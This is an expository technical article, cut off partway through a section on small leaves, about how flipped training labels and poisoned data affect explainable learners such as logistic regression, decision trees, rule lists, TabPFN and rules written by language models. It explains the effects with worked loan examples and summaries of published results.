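# How label noise and adversarial training data affect explainable learners, from logistic regression to rules written by language models

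## The learners, the kinds of corrupted data and the measures of damage

Explainable machine learning deals with predictions that a person can explain. Much of it involves classification, in which a program fits a model to past cases, each with a known outcome or *label*, and uses the model to label new ones. A bank that refuses a loan often has to give the applicant a reason, and a doctor who acts on a risk score will want to know how it was produced. The prediction and the reason for it both depend on the training data, which contain errors because clerks mistype, annotators disagree, diagnostic tests fail, and people sometimes alter records on purpose.

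How much harm those mistakes do may depend on how the explanation was produced. Researchers have studied older readable models under bad labels for decades, but rules that a large language model writes after reading labelled examples are much newer. Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, introduced one method of producing such rules and listed as an open question how well it withstands noise and adversarial changes compared with traditional explainable models.

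### One loan decision, three arrangements

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans. Each record gives the applicant's income, the share of that income already going to debts, the number of payments missed in the past two years, and a label that is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The lender wants to predict the label for new applicants and give a reason to those it refuses.

The simplest approach is to fit a model short enough to read. Logistic regressions, decision lists and small decision trees are examples, and a method that produces such a model is a *transparent learner*. The printed model is the explanation, in the sense that anyone who followed it by hand would always reach the computer's answer. Baker calls an explanation *concordant* with a model when the two always give the same result. Baker argues that a company can sensibly give up some accuracy for the legal guarantee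 that the explanation it gives a customer is exactly the model it used.

Alternatively, the lender can show a sample of the records to a language model and ask for a rule. Anyone can read the rule, though nobody can follow how the model arrived at it. Either ordinary code or a language model then applies such *language-model-written rules*. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a system in which each rule is a short Python function that runs without a language model. In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model writes rules for text and patches them after failures on held-out examples, and the result is a deterministic program. Baker's method, Narrative Learning, keeps the rule in English. An "overseer" model writes the instructions, and a cheaper "underling" model reads them and labels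 each case. Code executes a rule exactly as written, but a language model may misapply it, so a bad score for an English rule may be due to the rule or to the model applying it. Baker had to give up on one small model, phi-4, because it could not follow the overseer's instructions correctly.

The lender can instead train an *opaque learner*, such as a neural network or a large ensemble of trees, whose fitted model no person can follow step by step. A second program then describes how the model behaves. This description, called a *post-hoc explanation*, only approximates the model, so it can be wrong even when the model's prediction is right.

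### What each learner produces

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and squeezes the total into a probability:

P(repaid) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

A logistic regression model of loan repayment might use z = 1 + 0.02 × (income in thousands) − 1.5 × (missed payments). An applicant with an income of 50,000 and one missed payment has z = 0.5 and a repayment probability of 0.62. A second missed payment lowers z to −1 and the probability to 0.27. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) describes fitting as choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Fitting treats every label as correct, so wrong labels directly affect the weights.

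A *decision list* is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first match decides:

1. If the applicant missed three or more payments, predict default.
2. If debts take less than 30% of income, predict repayment.
3. Otherwise, predict default.

Order matters, since an applicant with four missed payments and no debts fails at the first line and never reaches the second. CORELS, a well-known list learner, searches a fixed set of conditions for the list with the best trade-off between accuracy and length. Language models also produce lists, such as a Narrative Learning output for the passengers of the Titanic that has three conditions followed by a default. Other rule learners don't order their rules. SLIPPER, the older algorithm that CLIPPER descends from, gives each rule a weight and adds up the weights of the rules that match. RuleFit combines rules with a linear model.

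A *decision tree* asks one question at a time and sends each case left or right until it reaches a leaf, where the majority label among the training cases becomes the prediction. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2016), in *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise*, give the usual criterion for choosing a question. If a split sends a fraction a of the cases at a node to the left, its gain is

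G(node) − [a × G(left) + (1 − a) × G(right)],

where G measures how mixed the labels are. One common choice is the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), with p the share of positive labels. Say 60 of 100 borrowers at a node repaid, which gives an impurity of 0.48. Asking whether the applicant ever missed a payment sends 50 borrowers to each side, of whom 45 repaid on the left and 15 on the right. The two impurities are 0.18 and 0.42, their average is 0.30, and the gain is 0.18. The algorithm tries every available question, keeps the one with the highest gain and repeats the process on each side. Everything below a split depends on it, so a handful of wrong labels near the top can rewrite a whole branch.

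The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) represents a post-hoc explanation as a function g(f, x) of the model f and the input x. The most studied form, *feature attribution*, divides a single prediction among the features so that their contributions add up to it: f(x) = g₁ + g₂ + … For example, if a neural network puts an applicant's chance of repayment at 0.30, the contributions might be 0.45 for income, −0.05 for debts and −0.10 for missed payments. These numbers explain that one prediction but, unlike a decision list, don't show how to compute the next one.

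### Wrong labels, wrong features and deliberate changes

*Label noise* means wrong class labels that no adversary chose. With two classes, the *flip rate* r is the probability that a training label has switched to the other class. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish three cases by what the flip rate depends on. Under *symmetric* noise, it is the same for every record, as when a tired clerk mistypes outcomes at random. Under *class-dependent* noise, it differs between the two classes, as it would if the lender's software recorded late repayments as defaults but never recorded a default as a repayment. Under *feature-dependent* noise, it varies with the record's features, so errors might be more common among self-employed borrowers whose payments arrive on irregular dates. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites medical examples of each: rapid COVID tests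 with a fixed failure rate, chest X-rays whose error rate depends on the disease, and diagnoses whose error rate differs between racial groups.

Wrong labels can differ in how much harm they do. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, damaged images and tabular records in known ways, had a pool of classifiers label the damaged versions, and used those labels as training noise. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed in ways that did not appear at comparable levels of noise from fallible labellers. Most experiments still use symmetric flips because they are easy to generate and analyse, but the results carry over only partly to messier noise.

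*Feature noise* corrupts the inputs but not the label. Islam and colleagues divide feature noise in tabular data into missing values and altered values, including wrong units, scaling errors and swapped entries. In the loan file, a monthly income entered in the yearly column would be an altered value. Feature errors can also cause label errors, for example when an employee misjudges whether a loan counts as repaid because the record is garbled.

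*Poisoning* means deliberately altering, adding or removing training data to change the fitted model or its explanation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes data poisoning as a training-stage attack in which an adversary controls part of the training set. Some attackers can also set the labels of the records they tamper with, but in *clean-label* poisoning they can change only the features. The attacker may aim to degrade the model for all users, to change the outcome for a few chosen targets, or to plant a *backdoor*, a pattern that causes an error whenever it appears in a later input.

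An attacker can do more damage than random noise with the same number of wrong labels by choosing which records to mislabel. Twenty wrong labels make up 2% of the lender's file. If they are scattered at random, on average fewer than one falls among the 30 records from a particular small town. If all 30 of those borrowers repaid and an attacker flips 20 of their labels, the file shows 10 repayments and 20 defaults for the town, and a tree with a leaf for that town will refuse its applicants.

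Altering an input only at prediction time is a different problem, which NIST calls *evasion*. An applicant who moves a debt into a relative's name before applying exploits the fitted model without changing it. Tolerance of bad training labels does not protect against evasion, and a readable list may even be easier to evade because anyone can see the thresholds. Baniecki and Biecek make the same distinction for explanations. A small change to an input can alter the explanation of a fixed model, whereas poisoned training data alter the model and, through it, the explanation. Their survey also uses "data poisoning" for attacks that leave the model fixed and alter only the data from which the explanation method computes its summary.

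### What symmetric flips do to a probability

Take a group of applicants who look alike on paper, and let p be the share who really repay. Each label then flips with probability r, regardless of anything else about the record. A recorded repayment can arise in two ways: the borrower repaid and the label survived, which has probability p(1 − r), or the borrower defaulted and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − p)r. The share of recorded repayments is therefore

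p' = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (1 − 2r)p + r.

With p = 0.9 and r = 0.2 this gives 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The group looks a good deal riskier than it is, but most of its labels still read "repaid". That holds generally, as subtracting one half from both sides shows:

p' − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½).

When r is below ½, the factor (1 − 2r) is positive, so p' falls on the same side of ½ as p and the best guess for the group does not change. At r = ½, every group shows 50% and the labels carry no information. Above ½, the majority reverses. With c classes, the threshold is (c − 1)/c, according to *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022). It is therefore lowest for binary classification, while a problem with 1,000 classes can in theory tolerate more than 99% uniform noise.

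The result is weaker than it looks, partly because it describes proportions in unlimited data. A leaf with five training records, drawn from a group where 90% repay, has a majority of defaults less than 1% of the time. At a flip rate of 0.2, the chance rises to 11%. With 25 records and the same flip rate, it is about 0.5%. Noise therefore affects small leaves and narrow rules first, which matters for learners valued for dividing the data into readable pieces.

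It also applies to a cut-off of one half. A lender that approves only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying would accept the group at 0.9 and refuse it at 0.74. To undo the effect, the lender would have to lower its cut-off to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.68, which requires knowing r.

Class-dependent noise can change which label is in the majority. Suppose 40% of repaid loans are recorded as defaults and no defaults are recorded as repaid. A group with a true repayment rate of p = 0.7 then has a recorded rate of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the best decision appears to change from approval to refusal. This noise satisfies the standard condition in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), that the two flip rates sum to less than one. The condition keeps the labels informative, because a loan is still more likely to be recorded as repaid if it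 was repaid than if it defaulted, but it does not guarantee that the majority label stays the same.

### Scoring against clean and noisy labels

The same bookkeeping applies to a model's mistakes. Let e be its error rate against the true labels, and let the test labels flip at rate r independently of where the model errs. The model disagrees with a recorded label if it was wrong and the label survived, or if it was right and the label flipped:

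e' = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + (1 − 2r)e.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove a version for any number of classes, which reduces to this one when there are two. At r = 0.2, a perfect model (e = 0) scores 80% on the noisy labels. A model with 90% true accuracy scores 74% and one with 70% scores 62%, so a real gap of 20 points shrinks to 12. Toner and Storkey illustrate the effect with eight images from a web search for chihuahuas, four of which are muffins. A classifier that recognises every chihuahua and rejects every muffin has a *clean accuracy* of 100% and a noisy accuracy of 50%.

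High accuracy on noisy training labels can mean that a classifier has fitted the mistakes. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy problem with eight possible inputs and a flip rate of 25%. With eight training examples, a classifier that maximises training accuracy fits all of them, including the mistakes, and gets 75% on clean data. With 32, it can no longer fit every example because the same input appears with contradictory labels. Its training accuracy drops to 75% and its clean accuracy rises to 100%.

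Symmetric noise preserves the ranking of models, because e' rises whenever e does. Toner and Storkey prove that no other kind of noise guarantees this for every set of models and every dataset. In one of their examples, with 42% of labels corrupted asymmetrically, choosing a decision tree's depth by its accuracy on noisy validation labels led to a clean accuracy 18% below the best available. A neural network on the same data avoided this problem because its clean and noisy accuracy peaked at almost the same time. Chen and colleagues conclude that noisy validation labels are reliable under class-dependent noise too, provided examples of each class keep their correct label more often than they receive any particular wrong one. But their theorem requires a perfect classifier among the candidates. A two-question tree or a four-line decision list will seldom be perfect, so the guarantee is least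 likely to apply to models simple enough for people to read.

Careful experiments avoid this difficulty by corrupting the training labels but not the test labels. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) adds noise to the training and validation sets only, and Toner and Storkey score all their methods on clean test sets. Accuracy measured this way is called *clean test accuracy*. Where clean labels are unavailable, an experimenter who knows r and trusts the symmetry assumption can solve for e, but the estimate is less precise. Chen and colleagues calculate that 1,000 noisy validation examples are enough to estimate noisy accuracy to within 4.8 points with 99% confidence; at r = 0.2, that corresponds to 8 points of clean accuracy. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) find, more encouragingly, that at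 realistic error rates surprisingly few noisy test examples can replace one perfectly labelled example. They also derive bounds for the harder case in which the labeller and the classifier tend to err on the same examples.

### Three kinds of damage

The most familiar damage is lower accuracy on clean test data. Accuracy is an average, so it can conceal a lot about individual cases. In an example from Nagaraj and colleagues, a disease affects 10% of patients and the test misses 10% of those who have it. Only 1% of labels are wrong, but any patient with a negative result could be one of the missed cases. The researchers call this a "lottery of mistakes" and prove that a learner that corrects for the noise on average still cannot identify which individual predictions to distrust.

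Corrupted data can also change a model's explanations while leaving its predictions almost unchanged. Suppose the lender's records include credit limits, which closely track income. A decision list learned from clean labels might refuse applicants who earn less than 25,000, while one learned from noisy labels might refuse those with a credit limit below 2,000. If the lists disagree about one applicant in 200, test accuracy hardly changes, but nearly every refused applicant gets a different reason and different advice about what to change. The problem is milder in logistic regression, where flipped labels tend to shrink the coefficients towards zero, which understates every reason without necessarily reversing a decision.

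Explanations of opaque models shift even when the data stay the same, so a study of noise needs a no-noise baseline. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports on 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds and explained with SHAP, a widely used attribution method. The order of importance was unstable across models for 102 pairs of features, 23% of the total. An experimenter who flipped some labels, retrained once and found two features in a new order could not tell whether the noise or the seed caused the change.

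The remaining kind of damage is failed *rule recovery*, where the learned rule does not match the rule that generated the data. Suppose borrowers default exactly when their debts exceed 40% of income, but a learner produces the rule "two or more missed payments". If the two conditions coincide for 95% of the applicants on file, the wrong rule scores 95%, and it keeps that score only while new applicants resemble the old ones. Testing for recovery requires knowing the true rule, which restricts it to artificial tasks. *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model ten examples of a hidden rule, such as a cipher or addition in base 7, with some of the examples wrong, and asks it to write the rule as a Python function. It then runs the function on ten clean test cases and counts the task as solved only if all ten outputs are correct. This is far stricter than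 average accuracy, though two different functions can still agree on those ten cases and differ on others.

Totals across tasks also hide failures of recovery. A model might solve 50 of 100 tasks from clean examples and 50 from noisy ones, but lose 15 of the original 50 and gain 15 others. Li and colleagues therefore also compute a *consistency score*, the share of tasks that are solved in both conditions or unsolved in both. In this example the score is 70%, although accuracy is unchanged.

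## Linear models and an opaque tabular model trained on flipped labels

Logistic regression is linear in the *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of repayment. Each weight is the change in log-odds when its feature rises by one unit, so the effect of wrong labels on the explanation is easy to calculate. Symmetric noise, which flips each label with probability r, replaces p with (1 − 2r)p + r and so changes the log-odds that the weights are fitted to.

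### Why the weights shrink

In the earlier group, 90% of borrowers repay, but at a flip rate of 0.2 only 74% are recorded as repaying. The recorded log-odds of repayment therefore fall from ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. Repayment is still the best guess, but the evidence for it looks less than half as strong.

The amount of shrinkage depends on how clear the case was. Close to p = ½, the noise multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − 2r, here 0.6. For very safe borrowers it does more, because the recorded share can never exceed 80% and the noisy log-odds can never exceed ln 4 = 1.39. The loan model used earlier, z = 1 + 0.02 × (income in thousands) − 1.5 × (missed payments), gives these values for applicants who earn 50,000:

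| Missed payments | True share repaid | True log-odds | Recorded share at r = 0.2 | Noisy log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 2.00 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.27 | −1.00 | 0.36 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 0.08 | −2.50 | 0.25 | −1.12 |

Each missed payment actually lowers the log-odds of repaying by 1.5. In the noisy column the drops are 0.69, 0.87 and 0.55, and a line fitted to all four rows falls by roughly 0.7 per missed payment. A lender that printed the noisy model would tell customers that a missed payment halves their odds of repaying, when it cuts them by more than three quarters. Both models would give the same decisions, since the log-odds in both columns change sign between one and two missed payments.

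Statisticians have studied flipped labels as misclassified outcomes. *Inference problems in binary regression model with misclassified responses* (2016) cites a 1999 analysis by Neuhaus of the bias and loss of precision, and states that ignoring the errors severely biases the estimates. *A General Approach for Simulation-based Bias Correction in High Dimensional Settings* (2020) describes the ordinary estimate as inconsistent, meaning it does not settle on the true weights however large the sample, and uses simulation to correct it.

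Correction is easiest when someone has measured the error rates separately, as manufacturers do for many diagnostic tests. According to *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023), existing methods can then recover unbiased odds ratios. The paper itself addresses a harder case, in which errors occur in both directions and depend on the patient's features, and there is no verified subsample. Without outside information, the flip rate has to be estimated from the data themselves, for instance from a recorded share of positives that levels off at 80%. *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (Duan, Ning and colleagues, 2021) derives the exact conditions under which this works, with health records in mind. It fails if the features have no effect on the outcome, because the weights then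 can't be separated from the error rates. Economists face the same bias in surveys about benefit programmes, and *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025) derives it for surveys where researchers have checked only some of the answers.

### When the boundary moves

The noisy log-odds in the table flatten at both ends, so a straight line cannot follow them, and the point where the fitted line crosses zero depends on where most of the data lie. If nearly all the borrowers on file have missed two or three payments, defaults far outnumber repayments and the line passes close to the last two rows. It then crosses zero at 0.97 missed payments instead of 1.33, so the model refuses an applicant with one missed payment, although 62% of such applicants repay. The noise did not change the best decision, but it made the log-odds nonlinear, so a linear model can no longer represent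 them.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give an exact formula for the displacement in *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA). LDA is closely related to logistic regression and also draws a straight boundary, but computes it from the average and spread of the features in each class. In one of their examples, 90% of cases belong to one class and 10% to the other, both classes follow normal distributions, and the flip rate is 0.3. The best possible classifier has an error rate of 7.0%, while the formula gives 8.6% for LDA with unlimited noisy data. The share of the smaller class that LDA misses rises much more, from 54% to 84%.

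The displaced boundary is parallel to the correct one, so LDA still ranks the features properly and only the intercept is wrong. The boundary is not displaced when the classes are equal in size. When they are unequal, LDA gets the intercept right at only one distance between the classes for any given flip rate. These results assume normally distributed features and do not transfer exactly to logistic regression, which fits its weights differently, but the same mismatch between a linear model and flattened log-odds causes the error in both.

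Class-dependent noise can alter the best decision itself, as it did for the lender whose software recorded 40% of repaid loans as defaults, and no choice of model will fix that. Let r₁ be the flip rate for repaid loans and r₀ the rate for defaults, with a sum below one. Cannings and colleagues prove that the majority label in a group with true repayment share p survives when

(r₁ − r₀) / [(2p − 1)(1 − r₀ − r₁)] < 1.

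For that lender the ratio is 0.4 / [0.6 × (2p − 1)], which for groups that mostly repay is below one only if p exceeds 0.83. Every group with a true repayment rate between 50% and 83% therefore switches from approval to refusal. If instead the flip rate varies with the features but is equal for both classes, the numerator is zero and the majority label stays the same wherever the flip rate is below one half. A linear model may still go wrong in this case. For example, extra noise among the self-employed shrinks their log-odds more than those of other borrowers, and the model's weights will change to fit this difference.

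### Long and Servedio's four examples

Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that symmetric noise can reduce a linear model to the accuracy of a coin toss. They studied *boosting*, which adds up the weighted votes of many simple classifiers. A booster usually picks the weights that minimise a loss, and the loss depends on the *margin*, the total vote multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). The margin is negative when the vote disagrees with the label. With a convex loss, an example's influence on the weights never weakens as its margin gets worse, so a label that the model confidently contradicts has a strong influence. The logistic loss is convex, and Long and Servedio (2021) list it in *The perils of being unhinged* among the losses that the theorem covers.

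The proof uses two features and four examples, all with the label +1, where γ is a small number:

- one "large margin" example at (1, 0);
- one "puller" at (γ, 5γ);
- two "penalizers", both at (γ, −γ).

A classifier that looks only at the first feature gets all four examples right. But to score the last three with any confidence, it needs a weight of around 1/γ, which produces a very large loss on every flipped copy of the large-margin example. A solution with lower total loss keeps the first weight small and relies on the second feature, where each unit of weight adds 5γ to the puller's score and subtracts only γ from each penalizer's. The fitted model then misclassifies both penalizers, which are half of the clean examples. *Smoothly Giving up* (Sypherd, Stromberg and colleagues, 2023) computes a case with the logistic loss, a flip rate of one third and γ = 0.05. The fitted weights are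 0.79 and 1.41, which gives each penalizer a score of 0.05 × 0.79 − 0.05 × 1.41 = −0.03.

For every flip rate between 0 and ½ and every convex loss that meets some mild conditions, some value of γ produces this failure. Stopping the algorithm early does not prevent it, and neither does capping the total size of the weights at a value fixed before seeing the data. Long and Servedio also ran a larger version with 21 two-valued features, 4,000 examples and 10% of labels flipped. An unweighted majority vote of the features classifies every clean example correctly, yet after 100 rounds the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost (which uses the logistic loss) and 27% for MadaBoost.

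Minimising the logistic loss over two weights is logistic regression without an intercept, so the theorem applies to it directly. An intercept would solve the four-example problem because all the labels are positive, but it no longer does so once a mirror image of each example is added with the opposite label. The theorem establishes that bad datasets exist, each built for a particular loss and flip rate. It gives no reason to expect chance-level accuracy from logistic regression on an ordinary loan dataset with 10% of its labels wrong.

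Later papers have often cited the result more broadly, and several of the summaries collected in *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) leave out the restriction to linear models. The published version of that work, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023), shows that this restriction alone causes the failure, not convex losses or boosting algorithms. At a flip rate of one third, the correct noisy log-odds are ln 2 = 0.69 for all four examples. A linear score of 0.69 at (1, 0) requires a first weight of 0.69, but a score of 0.69 at both the puller and the penalizers requires a first weight of 0.69/γ. A tree that scores each region separately avoids this conflict.

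One proposed way around the theorem was the "unhinged" loss, 1 − z for margin z. Symmetric label flips only rescale its average and add a constant, so the best weights (within a fixed limit on their size) stay the same. But in their 2021 note, Long and Servedio construct a small, perfectly separable dataset on which this loss gives 50% error even without noise. They acknowledge that it does reasonably well on natural data, but a guarantee that noise will not make a model worse is of little use if the model trained on clean labels is already inaccurate.

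### Two repairs that keep the weights readable

Tibshirani (2013), in *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, lets the model treat individual examples as mislabelled. Each training example i gets its own shift γᵢ (unrelated to the γ above), which is added to its log-odds:

P(label is 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + γᵢ))).

The fitting objective includes a penalty of λ|γᵢ| on each example's shift γᵢ, which keeps most shifts at zero. An example gets a nonzero shift only when its label contradicts the rest of the data strongly enough to outweigh the penalty, and the shift then limits the example's influence on the weights. Predictions don't use the shifts, so the final model can be interpreted as an ordinary logistic regression. The fitting problem remains convex, and standard software can solve it by treating each shift as the weight of an extra feature that is 1 for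 that example and 0 for all others.

In the main simulation, Tibshirani generated 500 training examples with ten features and flipped labels at different rates in the two classes. The test labels stayed clean:

| Class 0 flipped | Class 1 flipped | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 96.56% | 96.60% |
| 10% | 0% | 93.48% | 93.58% |
| 20% | 0% | 87.49% | 89.22% |
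| 30% | 0% | 80.40% | 84.15% |
| 30% | 10% | 84.16% | 86.63% |

The shifts do not hurt performance on clean data, and they recover some, but far from all, of the loss at high noise. The last two rows also show how one-sided errors move the boundary. Both models do better in the final row, even though about 20% of its labels are wrong, compared with about 15% in the row above, because errors in opposite directions partly offset each other.

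Tibshirani then tested the method on data with real labeling mistakes. One dataset records the activity of 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, nine of which biologists suspect are mislabeled. The method gave non-zero shifts to seven samples, all among those nine and all with the right sign. Another task was to decide whether a word names a person. One Mechanical Turk worker of average reliability labeled the training data, about 224,000 words. On professionally annotated news, the method scored an F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 83.22, compared with 81.19 for standard logistic regression. Nearly all the improvement came from finding more of the names, with recall rising from 85.87% to 90.47%. A rival model that estimated one flip rate per class had an F1 of 81.17.

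The other repair changes the loss. Researchers already had evidence that giving up convexity helps: *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which an older algorithm, BrownBoost, withstood flips that mislead AdaBoost. Sypherd and colleagues use the *alpha-loss*, which moves between convex and non-convex behaviour as a single setting α changes. For margin z, with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), it is

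α / (α − 1) × [1 − σ(z)^(1 − 1/α)].

This loss becomes the logistic loss as α approaches 1, and at α = ½ it is AdaBoost's exponential loss. It is not convex when α is above 1. With the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the score has magnitude 0.73 for an example at a margin of −1 and 0.99 for one at −5. At α = 2 the magnitudes are 0.38 and 0.08, so an example that the model gets badly wrong has almost no influence.

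Sypherd and colleagues prove that for any finite α above 1, an optimum exists that classifies all four of Long and Servedio's examples correctly. In the case computed above, α = 3 gives weights of about 41.6 and 0. On the 21-feature version with 10% noise, boosting one-question trees with α above 1 raised clean test accuracy by about 25% over the convex settings. Deeper trees removed the difference between the losses, which fits the diagnosis of Mansour and colleagues.

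A more useful test for explanations is whether flipped labels change the weights. Sypherd and colleagues took 864,154 responses to a US COVID-19 survey, 14% of them reporting a positive test, and kept eight features, including age, cough and loss of smell or taste. They fitted ordinary logistic regression to the original labels, flipped some labels, refitted with various values of α, and measured how far the new weights were from the old ones. Values of α above 1 brought the new weights closer to the originals at both flip rates. The results also became more variable as α grew, since a non-convex loss is harder to minimise reliably. The original labels were self-reported, so the experiment shows how well the method recovered the original fit, which may itself contain errors.

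Both repairs assume that wrong labels are hard to fit, but correct labels on unusual cases are also hard to fit. If a borrower missed four payments and then repaid in full, the correct label looks exactly like a clerical error. Tibshirani makes this objection to methods that delete suspicious examples before training. It applies less to shifts and the alpha-loss, which only reduce such an example's influence. One-sided errors are worse, because if most of a group's repayments are recorded as defaults, the correct labels look out of place.

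Neither method is new. The recent papers on misclassified outcomes model the label errors explicitly to recover the weights, while researchers interested mainly in prediction have turned to large pretrained models, whose weights are not readable.

### TabPFN on clean and corrupted labels

TabPFN is a neural network for tabular data. Its developers trained it once, on about 130 million synthetic datasets, to predict the labels of held-out rows. Given labelled training rows and unlabelled rows from a new problem, it predicts the missing labels without adjusting its roughly seven million parameters. It is opaque and a natural comparison for the linear models.

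Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, compared it with LDA and *k-nearest neighbours* (k-NN), which labels a case by majority vote among the most similar training examples. They borrowed their two data-generating models from Cannings and colleagues. Both have five features:

- In the linear model, 90% of cases belong to class 1. The features are normally distributed, and only the first differs between the classes, with an average of 1.5 in class 1 and −1.5 in class 0. The best boundary is a straight one.
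- In the curved model, the features are uniform between 0 and 1, and the chance of class 1 grows with the distance of the first two features from the centre of their square. The best rule predicts class 0 inside a circle of radius 0.35 and class 1 outside it.

The researchers flipped training labels symmetrically at rates from 0.1 to 0.4. They trained each method on a clean and a corrupted copy of every training set, tested it on 10,000 cases with clean labels, and repeated the process 1,000 times. They measured *excess risk*, the error rate minus that of the best possible classifier.

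With clean labels, TabPFN matched the best possible classifier on both models once it had more than 2,000 training examples. With 30% of labels flipped, it came close to that level with 5,000 or more examples. With 40% flipped, it still performed well, but it did markedly worse on small training sets than at 30%.

LDA cannot represent a circle, so it did badly on the curved model even with clean labels. On the linear model, where its assumptions hold exactly, Zhang and colleagues found that it had no robustness to label noise. The formula from Cannings and colleagues gives the increase in error that would remain even with unlimited training data. At a flip rate of 0.3, LDA's error rate rises from 3.4% to 4.4%, and the share of the minority class that it mislabels rises from 22% to 42%. At a flip rate of 0.1, the error rate rises by only about 0.03 percentage points, so any larger increase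 at that rate comes from having limited data.

k-NN makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary and can in theory overcome symmetric noise, at a price. Cannings and colleagues show that, for a given number of neighbours, flips multiply the random part of its excess error by 1 / (1 − 2r)², which is 6.25 at r = 0.3. In the experiment it coped fairly well on the curved model at low noise but was less robust than TabPFN elsewhere. TabPFN apparently behaves like a simple model where the data are simple and like a flexible one where they are not, a combination that neither LDA nor k-NN offers.

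This is good evidence about two artificial problems with symmetric noise. The study did not test class-dependent flips or include logistic regression in this comparison. Pretraining may also leave TabPFN weak on some problems. In a linear regression with 100 features that all mattered equally, it did much worse than ordinary least squares, and more data did not help. All the experiments used the second version of TabPFN. Its developers have since released TabPFN-2.5, TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, which accept far larger tables.

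The robustness also applies only to predicted labels. Excess risk measures only whether those labels are right, so the probabilities may still be inaccurate, and symmetric flips pull them towards one half. TabPFN also does not produce a rule that a refused applicant could read. In a separate experiment on numerical outcomes, Zhang and colleagues extracted readable coefficients by fitting a linear model to TabPFN's predictions, but this is a post-hoc explanation, and they did not test it with flipped labels.

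## Decision trees and rule lists against a pretrained rule inducer

Each leaf of a decision tree predicts from its own records, so the tree doesn't have to fit one straight line to flattened log-odds. But each leaf has fewer records to learn from, and wrong labels do the most harm in small groups. The harm flipped labels do to a tree or a rule list therefore depends largely on how small those groups can become.

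### Why the best split stays the best

Ghosh and colleagues prove that symmetric noise does not change which split a tree prefers, given enough data. For the Gini impurity the proof is short. If p is the share of positive labels at a node, then

2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)².

Flips at rate r multiply the distance p − ½ by (1 − 2r), so they multiply its square by (1 − 2r)². In the formula for a split's gain, the ½ cancels and every other term has the same factor:

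noisy gain = (1 − 2r)² × clean gain.

Every candidate split loses the same proportion of its gain, so their ranking stays the same. A split divides records by their features alone, so the same records go left and right as before, and the same argument applies at the next node down.

In the earlier loan example, asking about missed payments separated a group where 90% repaid from one where 30% did, for a gain of 0.18. At r = 0.3, the recorded repayment rates are 66% and 42%, and the gain falls to 0.029, or 16% of its original value.

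The same holds for two other criteria. The "twoing" rule, which ranks splits exactly as Gini does when there are two classes, also keeps (1 − 2r)² of its value, and a criterion that counts misclassified records keeps 1 − 2r. Entropy, however, can change its ranking, as a counterexample from Ghosh and colleagues shows. In it, 30% of the records at a node are positive. One split produces two halves that are 10% and 50% positive. Another separates a smaller group that is 1% positive from a remainder that is 42% positive. Entropy ranks the second split higher with clean labels and the first higher when 40% of labels have flipped. It gives extra weight to almost pure groups, and at that flip rate no group looks almost pure. The researchers suspect that the example is unusual, because entropy chose the same split with and without noise in many simulations.

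The analysis so far assumes unlimited data. Label noise shrinks the real gains but hardly reduces the random variation between samples. Suppose a node has 100 borrowers, and the tree can split on missed payments or on any of 20 irrelevant features. By chance alone, the best irrelevant split will typically show a gain of about 0.02. This is far below the 0.18 gain from missed payments without noise, but at r = 0.3 that gain averages only about 0.03, and the tree picks an irrelevant feature roughly four times in ten. With 1,000 borrowers, the best irrelevant gain drops to about 0.002 and the problem disappears.

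Ghosh and colleagues show that the number of records needed to rank two splits reliably grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2r)², where r is the fraction of labels flipped. This factor is 6.25 at r = 0.3 and 25 at r = 0.4. They checked this on a checkerboard of two features and four squares. The tree reached about 95% accuracy on clean test data with 400 training examples when 20% of labels were flipped, and needed 4,000 at 40%, a tenfold increase compared with the ninefold increase the formula predicts.

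### Small leaves

As label noise increases, small leaves are the first to get the wrong majority label. At r = 0.3, a leaf with a single record is wrong 30% of the time, while a leaf with 51 borrowers who all truly repaid is wrong about 0.1% of the time.

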